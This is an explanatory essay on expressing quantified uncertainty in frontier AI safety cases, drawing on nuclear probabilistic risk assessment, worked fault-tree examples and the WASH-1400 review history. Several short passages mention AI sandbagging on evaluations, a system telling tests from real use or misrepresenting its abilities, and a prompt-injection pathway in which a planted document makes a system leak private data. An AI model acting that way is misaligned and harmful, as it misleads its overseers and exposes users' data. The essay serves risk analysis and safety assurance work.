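# Carrying quantified uncertainty through AI safety cases

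## Safety cases, their yes-or-no claims, and where a probability can enter

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by test results and other evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry introduced the formal version in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the offshore, railway, aviation and car industries later adopted it. Under the older approach, a company mostly had to show that its design followed a set of rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this gave companies little reason to think through how their own systems could hurt people. Under a safety case, reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the company convincingly argues otherwise, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024).

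Since about 2024, governments and companies have tried to apply safety cases to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Typically, the developer writes the case before a major decision such as a release, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. The case usually concludes, without qualification, that the system poses no unacceptable risk. Nobody who writes this is certain of it, and a few researchers are now trying to express the doubt it leaves out as a probability.

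### The parts of a safety case

Many AI safety cases use a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. The top claim is the conclusion. It rests on subclaims, which rest on further subclaims, down to leaf claims specific enough for a test result, a document or an expert's opinion to support directly. An argument step joins each claim to the ones beneath it. In a decomposition, the author splits a claim into parts. For example, the claim that a model adds no serious cyber risk might be split into the claims that it doesn't help with familiar kinds of attack and that it doesn't help with new ones. In a substitution, the author replaces a claim that nobody can check with a checkable one. For example, the author might argue that the model is bad at finding software flaws because it did badly on a set of test problems about finding them.

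Every step of this kind depends on a condition, the sideclaim. The split has to cover everything, and the test problems have to resemble the real work. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, concede that sideclaims could count as ordinary premises, and keep them separate because leftover doubt so often gathers there. (Assurance 2.0 is their strict version of the method. An assessor first checks the logic, then hunts for objections, and only then assigns probabilities.)

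A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of the structure. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters by target. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim itself is false, such as a criminal group having already used the model to break into a power company. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as bugs in half the test problems. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim. For example, the model did fail the test problems, but real attackers would give it better tools.

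*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this structure to a single danger, cyberattack. It uses an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model could not do the harmful thing even with no safeguards in place. The top claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". A complete safety case would also include similar claims about chemical and biological weapons and about loss of control, which the template only sketches.

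The first step splits cyber risk into conventional and novel attacks, which by definition cover every attack. For conventional attacks, the developer then lists risk models, each a combination of an attacker, a method and a target. The worked example is a technical non-expert who, with the AI model's help, finds and exploits flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer needs to test only the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that an AI model too weak for simple attacks is unlikely to help with hard ones. The developer next chooses proxy tasks, in this case "capture the flag" puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. The pass mark is based on how people at different skill levels score. Finally, the developer runs the AI model on the puzzles and reports a score below that mark.

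The step from a low score to a statement about risk to society depends on several sideclaims: that the developer picked the right risk models, that the puzzles and the pass mark track real skill, that the evaluators drew out the model's full ability with good prompts, tools and fine-tuning, and that the model did not underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Any of these could be false even if every reported score is accurate.

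A developer can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks it relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues themselves name two defeaters. Harm might occur before monitoring detects it, and a developer has strong commercial reasons not to switch off its own product.

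The template dates from a period when developers relied largely on inability arguments. Barrett and colleagues expect safety cases for more capable models to need arguments about safeguards or trustworthiness instead. Those safety cases have the same structure and the same difficulty with the top claim.

### What the yes-or-no wording leaves out

"Unacceptable" implies a limit, but the template does not set one. Goemans and colleagues left it out deliberately, arguing that nobody can yet reliably tie evaluation scores to a numerical limit and that a number would make the methods look more rigorous than they are. Somebody outside the safety case must weigh the benefits and decide how much risk is acceptable.

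That position is honest, but two companies could both assert that their models pose no unacceptable cyber risk while tolerating risks that differ by a factor of a thousand, and no outsider could tell. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the consistency of such criteria across developers among the field's unsolved questions. Risks described only in words also cannot be added up. The template needs a sideclaim that the separate risks, each acceptable alone, are acceptable in total, and a reader cannot check it.

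Showing that a system meets a risk limit is harder than writing the limit down. For illustration, Buhl and colleagues sketch a limit under which a system is unacceptable if its yearly probability of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more.

Their example also specifies "per year", but the cyber claim gives no time period. The total risk depends on exposure. Suppose a model gives dangerous help on one query in ten million. A tester who sends it ten thousand queries will almost certainly see nothing wrong, but at a hundred million queries a day, the same model gives dangerous help about ten times daily. The kind of release also matters. A developer can withdraw a model that it serves from its own computers but cannot recall one whose weights anybody may download, so a claim about a downloadable model has to hold for as long as copies exist. Buhl and colleagues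 include an expiry condition in their sketch for a related reason. It requires the developer to write a new case once improvements in prompting, tools or further training exceed a set allowance.

The last omission is confidence. Goemans and colleagues write in their conclusion that "our claims are binary", meaning that they treat a claim supported by evidence as 100% true. They suggest giving each claim a probability and carrying the probabilities up the tree. Barrett and colleagues later tried this on a fragment of the template and found that a reasonably high probability for the top claim requires a very high probability for every leaf claim.

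### Chance and ignorance

An assessor who wants to fill these gaps with numbers has two kinds of uncertainty to describe. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation in the world, such as how many sensors will fail during a mission, an example from Bloomfield and Rushby. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the evidence for some property is conclusive.

In the cyber case, chance partly determines whether an attacker comes across an unpatched hospital network next March. The assessor also doesn't know whether success at capture-the-flag puzzles predicts success against that network, but that question has a definite answer. More research can reduce this second uncertainty but does little to reduce the first.

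A single probability can hide whether uncertainty comes from chance or from ignorance. Suppose two assessors each estimate a 1% chance of a billion-dollar attack in the coming year. One might know the rate of such attacks fairly well. The other might be 99% sure that the model is useless to attackers, but assume the attack will happen if it isn't. The first should limit access or strengthen defences, while the second should seek a better evaluation. Ignorance also doesn't average out over many uses, because if the evaluation's puzzles gave a misleading picture of the model, the same error applies to every user.

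### Three places to put the probability

*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) distinguishes three ways of bringing a probability into a safety case. An internal probability is part of the claim. The claims below it also contain probabilities, and the argument combines them using an accepted theory, such as the statistics of reliability testing. An external probability is outside the argument. The claim is yes-or-no, and the assessor states a degree of belief that it is true. With an indirect probability, the developer shows compliance with a standard and adopts the failure rate that regulators associate with it. In aviation software, for example, the most demanding level of the standard DO-178C is associated with a probability of failure of one in a billion (usually per hour of flight), and a much laxer level with one in a thousand.

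The cyber claim comes out quite differently in each form. The figures here are invented.

| Form | The cyber claim | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. | An argument and evidence |
| Internal | Over twelve months of access through the developer's own servers, the probability that use of the system causes a cyberattack costing more than $1 billion is at most 1 in 1,000. | A risk model that turns test results into a yearly rate |
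| External | The assessors are 90% confident that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. | A probability for each leaf claim and a rule for combining them |
| Indirect | The system meets level 2 of a recognised standard, and systems at level 2 have at most a 1 in 1,000 yearly probability of causing such an attack. | A standard with evidence behind its levels |

The internal version states the limit and the exposure, but not how much confidence the claim deserves. The external version states 90% confidence but leaves "unacceptable" undefined, so the reader can't tell what the 90% applies to. The indirect version relies on whoever wrote the standard to settle both matters. As Barrett and colleagues point out, no such standard exists for frontier AI, so each developer decides how much assurance is enough. Even in aviation, meeting the standard is only loosely linked to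 a failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that, if one assumes a faulty system will fail, a rate of one in a billion would require near-total certainty that the software has no critical fault, which they call "completely implausible".

They also warn against confusing 99.9% confidence that a system has no critical faults with a belief that it works 99.9% of the time. Deriving the second from the first also requires the probability that the system fails if it has a fault. For example, an assessor who is 90% confident that there is no fault, and who thinks a faulty system would fail on one use in a hundred, arrives at a failure probability of one in a thousand per use.

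### A failure rate and the confidence in it

One statement can combine the internal and external forms. In a later report, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest handling chance inside the claim and ignorance outside it, so that assessors state with confidence *c* that the failure rate is below *p*. The manifesto for their method, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), includes the phrase "95% confidence that the reliability is better than three nines" (99.9%). In this form, the cyber claim would be that the assessors are 90% confident that the yearly probability of a billion-dollar attack is at most 1 in 1,000.

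Software reliability researchers used this form well before anyone thought of applying it to language models. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) considered claims about the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails on one randomly chosen use. A claim that this probability is below one in a thousand is never certain, so they wanted engineers to also state their confidence in the claim as a probability.

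Barrett and colleagues explain the two layers with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sun for tomorrow, and over the years such predictions have come true 19 times in 20. The forecast is a claim about tomorrow's weather, and the 95% is how often such forecasts are right. That figure comes from a long record of forecasts and outcomes. The AI version is weaker because the developer of a new kind of model has hardly any record of past safety cases that turned out right or wrong, so its 90% is a judgement.

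For a given state of knowledge, *c* cannot fall as *p* rises. A failure rate below one in 100,000 is also below one in 1,000, so it would be incoherent to have less confidence in the weaker claim than in the stronger one. On the same evidence, an assessor might be 60% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, 85% confident that it is below one in 10,000 and 97% confident that it is below one in 1,000. These are three points on a single curve of *c* against *p*.

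Engineers sometimes make a weaker claim so that they can be more confident in it. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, examines a common informal version of this, in which an expert who is 99% confident of a very low failure rate claims only something much weaker. Barrett and colleagues see the same choice for an AI developer, who can claim with low confidence that the system poses no cyber risk at all, or with more confidence that the chance of losses above some figure is below some percentage.

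A developer can report whichever point on the curve looks best, perhaps an impressive rate with the confidence in small print. A regulator or board can prevent this by fixing the rate *p* in advance and asking for the confidence *c*, or the reverse. Even an honestly reported pair does not bound the overall chance of harm, because 90% confidence in a low rate leaves a 10% chance that the rate is higher, and the pair does not specify how much higher.

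### Arguments over using numbers at all

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the dispute with two American disasters. One is the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Officials had judged beforehand that the plan had a "fair chance". Readers interpreted the phrase differently, and the confusion contributed to the failure. A percentage might have been wrong, but readers would have been arguing about the same estimate.

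The space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986, is their example of the opposite danger. Engineers had serious worries about how the rubber O-ring seals in the boosters would behave in the cold, but they expressed them in words, and managers relied on quantitative risk estimates and launched. Those estimates understated the epistemic uncertainty, so the managers in effect had a failure rate without any measure of how confident they could be in it.

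Read this way, Challenger is an argument against giving a rate without a stated confidence, more than against using probability at all. A stated confidence would have given the engineers a way to express their doubts, though managers under pressure could have ignored that second number as easily as a memo.

A more practical argument for numbers is that they help people decide where to put their effort. Aviation, industrial control and car-making all demand more assurance for parts whose failure would be worse, and a rough probability lets a developer decide which requirements to relax for the less critical parts. It can also show which leaf claims contribute most to the overall doubt, and so which experiment to run next. Bloomfield and Rushby want numbers mainly for such comparisons. In their scheme, an argument must pass the logical checks and the search for defeaters before anyone calculates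 probabilities.

Practitioners are mostly unconvinced by numerical methods. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 of them. Barrett and colleagues counted 13 with a negative view of these methods, one with a positive view, and five with no opinion or an unclear one. Some doubted that anyone could reduce qualitative evidence to a single figure, and some objected that the inputs are expert opinions, which vary. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful probabilities for them. The sample is small, and no more than two people said they used any one of the main numerical methods, so much of this scepticism comes from people without first-hand experience. Their views still matter because practitioners would have to produce the numbers.

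### Who writes AI safety cases, and an objection from safety engineers

In 2026 the closest thing to a working safety case for a frontier model comes from its developer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The company's own experts draft the report, and the chief executive and a designated officer approve it. Outside review is required if the report covers models above a high capability threshold and the company has removed significant information from the public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies, can also require it. In February the company also published a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that the model fell below the threshold that would have required one. It was finding that conclusion increasingly hard to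 reach with confidence.

The policy's wording leaves the role of numbers unsettled. In the policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) says that Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". In its recommendations for the industry, it calls for a "strong argument" that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but gives no figure for either phrase.

Research groups write most of the rest, as sketches and templates that are not for a particular product. In 2024, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) set out to be a hub for this work, with partners that included Apollo Research, Redwood Research, the Centre for the Governance of AI and two frontier developers.

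Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think these writers use the name "safety case" but leave out much of the practice. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases tend to start when the model is finished and argue that testers found nothing wrong with it. In older industries, a safety case begins with the design, continues until the system retires, and draws on decisions made along the way. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of choices engineers made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly argue that a safety case can only describe reasons for safety that the design already contains, and they suspect that machine-learning systems may lack the structure to contain any.

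Another complaint concerns the cyber template. Its claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks rests directly on three pieces of evidence, with no argument to explain why monitoring, a revision procedure and an emergency plan add up to no risk. The criticism is fair, and it matters here because an assessor cannot assign a probability to an inference that nobody has written down. Barrett and colleagues filled this gap by rebuilding the branch with hypothetical figures. They argue that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days, and that such an attack would do less than $1 billion of damage in that time. One of their sideclaims is that the steps of the shutdown follow one another without delay. An assessor can assign a probability to each of these statements.

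Feakins and colleagues also find too little systematic work on hazards to support the arguments, and they fear what engineers call "paper safety", in which a document only confirms a decision already made. Anthropic's recurring reports, which cover some models in internal use as well as released ones, partly address the point about timing, but they do not make safety part of the design from the first day of training.

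The York researchers expect many of the quantitative methods used in older industries to work poorly for systems as unpredictable as frontier models. But they define risk in the standard way, as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A developer who followed their advice to start with a hazard log would therefore need at least a rough estimate of each hazard's likelihood.

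## Building a risk model the way nuclear engineers do

A claim such as "the yearly probability of a billion-dollar attack is at most 1 in 1,000" needs a risk model, which is a calculation that turns facts about the parts of a system into a rate for the whole. Nuclear engineers have made such calculations, called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), since the 1970s. Like AI developers now, they worried about an accident that was too rare to count. But pumps, valves and operators failed often enough to leave records, and engineers could combine those failures to estimate how often a meltdown would happen.

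*Beware of the Assumptions* (Apostolakis, 2014) divides a nuclear probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) into three levels. Level 1 estimates how often the reactor core is damaged, level 2 estimates how often radioactive material then escapes the containment building, and level 3 estimates how the escape affects public health. A small level 1 study is enough to show the method.

### From a failed pump to a yearly frequency

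This example uses an imaginary reactor and invented figures. The analyst begins with an initiating event, which disrupts normal operation and requires the safety equipment to respond. Here, the event is a loss of normal cooling, which happens once in ten years on average.

The next step is to build an event tree, which runs forward from the initiating event and branches at each safeguard. If the emergency cooling starts, the reactor is safe. If it doesn't, the core overheats unless an operator connects a backup water supply in time. Suppose the operator fails one time in ten.

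The plant has no record of how often the whole emergency cooling system fails, because the plant has hardly ever needed it. So the analyst draws a fault tree, which runs backward from a failure to its causes and joins them with AND and OR. This system has two identical pumps, either of which can do the job alone, and both draw water through one valve. Emergency cooling fails if the valve sticks OR if both pump A AND pump B fail.

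Combining the two trees gives the minimal cut sets. A cut set is a combination of events that is enough to cause the accident, and it is minimal if the accident would not follow with any one of them taken away. This reactor has two:

- normal cooling stops, the valve sticks, and the operator fails;
- normal cooling stops, pump A fails, pump B fails, and the operator fails.

The list of cut sets is useful even before anyone estimates their probabilities. It shows that a single stuck valve disables both pumps, so adding a third pump would not remove that cut set.

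If the events are independent, the frequency of a cut set is the product of its members, and the accident frequency is roughly the sum over the cut sets. (The sum counts twice the case where the valve and both pumps all fail, which is negligible when the probabilities are small.) Write *f* for the frequency of the initiating event, *h* for the operator's failure probability, *v* for the valve's and *p* for each pump's. Then the accident frequency is

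*F* = *f* × *h* × (*v* + *p*²).

With *f* = 0.1 per year, *h* = 0.1, *v* = 0.00001 and *p* = 0.001, this comes to 1.1 accidents per ten million years.

But nobody knows *p* exactly. In a real study, every input gets a probability distribution, which the analyst derives from the plant's own records, from pooled records of similar equipment or, if neither exists, from expert judgement. Here only *p* is uncertain, so that the arithmetic is easy to check. The usual choice is a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which suits an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of several in either direction. With a median of 0.001 and an error factor of 10, the 95th percentile is ten times the median and the 5th percentile is a tenth of it, so the analyst is 90% confident that *p* lies between 0.0001 and 0.01. The mean is 0.0027, higher than the median because the high values pull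 it up.

Monte Carlo sampling carries this doubt through to *F*. A computer draws a value of *p* at random from the distribution, calculates *F*, stores the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. A draw of 0.004, for instance, gives 2.6 accidents per ten million years. The stored results form a distribution for *F*, which lets the analyst make the two-layer kind of claim. This claim uses a frequency to describe chance and a confidence level to describe the analyst's ignorance of the pumps. Here the analyst can be 95% confident that the frequency is below 11 per ten million years.

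### Two pumps, one unknown failure rate

That calculation used each draw of *p* for both pumps. Drawing separately for pump A and pump B would be wrong, because the pumps are the same model and the analyst estimated *p* for both from the same records. If those records make pump A look more reliable than it is, they make pump B look more reliable by the same amount. Engineers call this the state-of-knowledge correlation, and Apostolakis and Kaplan drew attention to it in 1981 in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations*.

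The size of the mistake depends on the spread of the lognormal. With separate draws, the mean probability that both pumps fail is the square of the mean of *p*, about 7 in a million. With a shared draw, it is the mean of *p*², about 50 in a million. The second figure is larger by a factor of exp(σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of *p*. For an error factor of 10, σ is ln 10 / 1.645, or 1.40, and the ratio is 7.1. Most of the danger comes from the chance that this model of pump is unreliable. The plant has either two unreliable pumps or none, but separate draws mostly pair an unreliable pump with a decent one.

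| Accidents per ten million years | Pumps drawn separately | Pumps drawn together |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Mean | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| 95th percentile | 3.6 | 11 |

The median does not move, so an analyst who looked only at the middle of the distribution would never notice the error.

The state-of-knowledge correlation remains even if the pumps never fail for a shared reason, because the same gap in the analyst's knowledge affects the estimates for both. It differs from common-cause failure, in which a flood or a maintenance mistake knocks out both pumps at once. Engineers account for common-cause failure separately, for example with the beta-factor model, which attributes a fixed share of each part's failures to causes that disable all similar parts together.

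The correlation usually matters little in a real plant, according to EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), guidance from the American electricity industry's research institute. In several sample models, accounting for it raised the total core-damage frequency by less than 10%. Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, says the effect is small because a plant has many different routes to core damage, most without paired identical parts, and because using a plant's own data leaves fewer parts that depend on one pooled estimate. But the effect can be large for particular accidents, such as EPRI's example of two like valves rupturing simultaneously. Choi also warns that software drops cut sets below a cutoff frequency to save time, so an analyst who ignores the correlation may lose a cut set that belonged in the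 model.

An AI developer's situation more often resembles the paired valves than the whole plant. Suppose a safety case rests on two filters built from the same underlying model and tested on the same collection of attacks. Multiplying the two average miss rates understates the risk by a factor that grows with the uncertainty about the tests, and the case has no long list of unrelated failure routes to dilute the error.

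Sampling also covers only the uncertainties that analysts have expressed as probability distributions. EPRI calls these parameter uncertainty and distinguishes them from model uncertainty, such as disagreement over how a pump's seals fail when they lose cooling. Analysts usually handle model uncertainty by rerunning the calculation under another assumption. Completeness uncertainty concerns what the model leaves out, and EPRI's examples include the ageing of materials and the effects of how a company organises itself. More Monte Carlo draws do not reduce this uncertainty, because they cannot add a missing cut set. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, has objected to such omissions. It said that plant studies assumed no damage from ageing and treated reactor pressure vessels as unable to fail, although embrittlement had forced the Yankee Rowe plant to close.

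### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

The first large application of these trees was the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It is also called WASH-1400, after its document number, or the Rasmussen report, after Norman Rasmussen, who led it. The study quantified both the probability and the consequences of accidents at American commercial reactors.

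The numbers became part of the political argument over nuclear power, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers with deliberately varied views. Their report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), is still one of the best things to read before trusting a PRA. The reviewers could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the error bounds were in general "greatly understated". They blamed thin data, an inability to quantify common-cause failures and some dubious statistics.

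The reviewers did not say whether the central estimate was too high or too low, because it had errors in both directions and nobody could tell which were bigger. The study had left out operators' ability to improvise, and regulators' habitual caution had influenced the choice of uncertain inputs, both of which made the estimate too pessimistic. But the study had probably given too little weight to common causes, and the reviewers did not believe its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. An AI developer who pads some estimates for safety and omits some hazards will likewise end up with a number that is neither a best guess nor an upper limit.

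Lewis and colleagues also wrote that a complete set of trees is "conceptually impossible". An analyst can instead give reasonable assurance that the omissions are small. They found the calculations very hard to follow from beginning to end, which had severely hindered outside review. Even so, they called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One member, Frank von Hippel, dissented in a footnote. He doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to show, with high confidence, that the probability of a core melt was well below the limit already set by experience. If he was right, a PRA could organise what people knew about reactors but could not provide much reassurance beyond the operating record.

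The NRC responded that it did "not regard as reliable" the study's figure for the overall risk, a statement that WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, has quoted in its newsletter. Industry analysts disputed the direction of the error. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, and at most 4 times too low. But it also estimated that the error bars were 13 times too small. A later journal article, *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981), cites an EPRI conclusion that the bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly" so. Lewis told an interviewer in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty. So critics and defenders agreed more about the width of the error bars than about the estimate itself.

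The study did better at ranking dangers. It found that small coolant leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed substantially to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues criticized the NRC for not reflecting this in its priorities. Six months after their review, in the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open, coolant leaked away and operators misread what was happening.

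The NRC's next major study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants. The NRC released a draft in April 1989 to update and extend the earlier study, and arranged a peer review because it intended to base policy on the results. The table of contents of the draft's technical appendix, *Issues Important to Quantification of Risk*, reads partly like a reply to Lewis. It includes the variables that analysts sampled to estimate accident frequencies and radioactive releases, and a separate section on common-cause failures.

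### Checking the predictions against real accidents

By 2014, American light-water reactors had run for 3,839 reactor-years with one core-damage accident, at Three Mile Island. Apostolakis, by then an NRC commissioner, compared this record with recent PRA results for 61 reactors. The record implies about one accident per 3,800 reactor-years, more than five times the PRAs' average rate of one per 21,000.

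One accident is very little evidence, though. At the rate in the PRAs, 3,839 reactor-years would produce 0.18 accidents on average, so there was about a one in six chance of seeing at least one. Apostolakis's statistical range for the historical rate, from about one in 70,000 to one in 1,300, includes the PRA average.

Apostolakis rejects the comparison for another reason. Dividing accidents by reactor-years assumes that every reactor in every year is interchangeable, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. But after Three Mile Island, the industry retrained its operators and the NRC tightened its rules on relief valves, among other changes. Apostolakis illustrates the problem with American presidents. Four assassinations in 211 years make the job look 48 times as deadly as a firefighter's, but nobody thinks this figure applies to a president with modern protection.

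The objection is reasonable, but if each accident brings reforms, and the reforms disqualify the accident as evidence about later plants, then no record of accidents can ever count against a PRA. People can also disagree about what to count, so someone who wants a high or low rate can find a defensible way to get it. A worldwide tally would include Chernobyl and Fukushima, and whoever made it would have to decide whether Fukushima, where three reactors melted down, was one event or three.

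Apostolakis concludes that PRAs "do not 'predict' the future" and that their purpose is to inform decisions with current knowledge. This fits half a century of experience, which supports PRA as a way of finding weak points but leaves the accuracy of its final frequencies largely untested. AI developers who borrow the method can expect it to be more dependable for finding weak points than for estimating how often failures will occur.

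### An adaptation for AI

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) keep the chain of events from cause to harm but change how assessors find these chains and how precisely they state the result. Their spreadsheet guides assessors through the framework.

Wisakanto and colleagues start from the AI system's aspects, whereas a nuclear analyst can start from a list of equipment. They sort these aspects into capabilities such as planning, domain knowledge such as biochemistry, affordances such as internet access, and the areas of life where harm would occur. The assessor takes one aspect at a time, holds the others fixed, and asks what harm would become possible if this one reached the highest level plausible for the system. The assessor also considers harm the system could cause by doing a task well, such as devising a new scam, or badly, such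 as running a financial market on a mistaken theory of cause and effect. Deeper versions of the assessment then consider aspects in pairs, because cybersecurity knowledge, for example, is more dangerous in a system that also has privileged access to a network.

An assessor models each hazard as a risk pathway. In one example, an AI system can add outside documents to its own reference library. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, which the system saves and later retrieves to answer a routine question. The system then follows the instructions and sends private data to a stranger. The assessor can trace this pathway forward, as in an event tree, or backward from the data leak, as in a fault tree.

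The framework groups the estimates into bands of severity and likelihood. Severity has six levels, from at least one death or $10 million of damage up to at least 500 million deaths. Likelihood has nine, most of them a factor of ten wide. Suppose an assessor gives a 50% probability that a model has some hacking capability, a 4% probability that someone misuses that capability within the year if it exists, and a 10% probability that the misuse then causes $1 billion of damage. Multiplying these gives a probability of 1 in 500, which is likelihood level 6. Damage of $1 billion is severity level 2. A lookup table converts the pair into risk level 4 on a scale from 0 to 9.

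Bands are a reasonable response to weak evidence, and Wisakanto and colleagues defend them as a guard against false precision. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. But a single final band, unlike a distribution, does not show how uncertainty compounds across steps. An assessor who knows each of three steps only to within a factor of ten knows their product only to within a factor of a thousand. Under the framework, assessors are supposed to consider how the steps depend on one another and log their assumptions and the quality of their evidence, so a careful assessor can note that two steps rest on the same doubtful test. But the lookup table uses only the final severity and likelihood levels, so the resulting risk level does not show this shared doubt. The likelihood scale also has no level for a one-in-a-billion scenario, because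 its second-lowest level ends at one in 100 million and its lowest starts at one in a trillion.

A risk report card then gives the highest risk level of any scenario, both for each group of aspects and for the whole system. When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the highest well-argued estimate stands. Using the highest value keeps an average from hiding a high-risk scenario. But unlike a nuclear PRA, which adds up the contributions of its cut sets, the report card's overall level doesn't reflect the number of scenarios. A system with forty separate level 6 scenarios gets the same overall level as a system with one, although a companion table does count the scenarios at each level. The overall level can therefore serve as a warning, but a developer could not use it as the yearly probability in a safety case.

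Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend on judgement and that another team might not reproduce them. Their published version was an early test release.

### Where the nuclear assumptions break down

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and concluded that classical PRA suits AI poorly without major changes. Their main reason is that PRA assumes analysts can list failure modes in advance, while a language model works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. Reactor analysts never had a complete list either, as Lewis and colleagues insisted, but a level 1 study has a single end state, core damage, and physics limits the ways of reaching it. A general-purpose model has no single end state. An analyst can define one by narrowing the claim, for example to billion-dollar attacks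 on infrastructure over twelve months, but the analysis then covers nothing outside that claim.

PRA also needs parts whose behaviour is stable. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that developers do not assemble a model from components they designed. They fit billions of parameters to data, so the model has no part, like a pump, whose failure rate can be looked up. This rules out a fault tree of the model's own workings, at least for now, but analysts can still build one for the safeguards around the model. Input filters, monitors, account checks and the staff who can switch the service off are separate parts with separate jobs, and Barrett and colleagues' seven-day shutdown argument already has the form of an event tree. The nuclear method therefore transfers best to safety cases that rely on safeguards, with the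 model treated as a single component whose behaviour has to be estimated by other means.

Touzet and colleagues list the lack of historical data among the main sources of uncertainty about AI, which is plainly right for catastrophes. For ordinary failures, a developer may have more data than a power company, since a filter that handles millions of requests a day can produce more trials in a week than a pump does in its lifetime. But those failure counts may no longer apply once the system changes. Apostolakis would not treat reactors before and after 1979 as interchangeable, and an AI developer may replace the model, the filter and the users' tools several times in one year.

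The most damaging assumption to get wrong is that there is no adversary. An analyst may multiply the failure probabilities of two pumps because neither pump times its failure to coincide with the other's, but an attacker will wait for one safeguard to be down before attacking the next, and will search the cut sets for the easiest to exploit. Attackers can also retry. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a test in which red-teamers, people hired to attack the system, get past a safety filter 30% of the time. If attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The event tree should therefore use the probability that a determined person gets through over a whole campaign, which depends on how many attempts the developer allows before closing the account.

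The AI system may also act somewhat like an adversary. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that an advanced system could discover and exploit failure modes that its designers missed, or misrepresent its own abilities. A pump fails about as often on a test bench as in the plant, but if an AI system can tell a test from real use, its test record may be a poor guide to its failure rate in service, however many trials were run.

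## Deciding whether an evaluation result supports a probability

Every branch of an event tree needs a probability, and an AI developer will usually look for one in its evaluation results. Suppose testers send a chatbot 3,000 requests and a grader marks three of the answers as harmful. The developer would like to write "1 in 1,000" on the branch. That is the share of harmful answers in the test. It also estimates how often the public will get harmful answers, but only if the test meets five conditions:

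- failure has a definition that different people would apply in the same way;
- the claim names the population of uses that it covers;
- the trials are a random sample from that population;
- the judge, whether a person or a program, can tell a failure from a success;
- the system behaves in tests as it does in use.

A result that meets all five conditions gives a frequency. One that falls short may still give a bound, or a probability conditional on a particular kind of attacker or user. Some results give a reason to be more confident in a claim but don't give a number.

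### What the conditions rule out

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* that a language model, unlike ordinary software, has no specification to depart from, so the assessor has to define failure. In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 47.1% of a set of programming tasks when only its first attempt counted, and 49.4% when any of three attempts could pass. The gap is small for code, which either runs or doesn't, but it could be much larger for something like "dangerous help".

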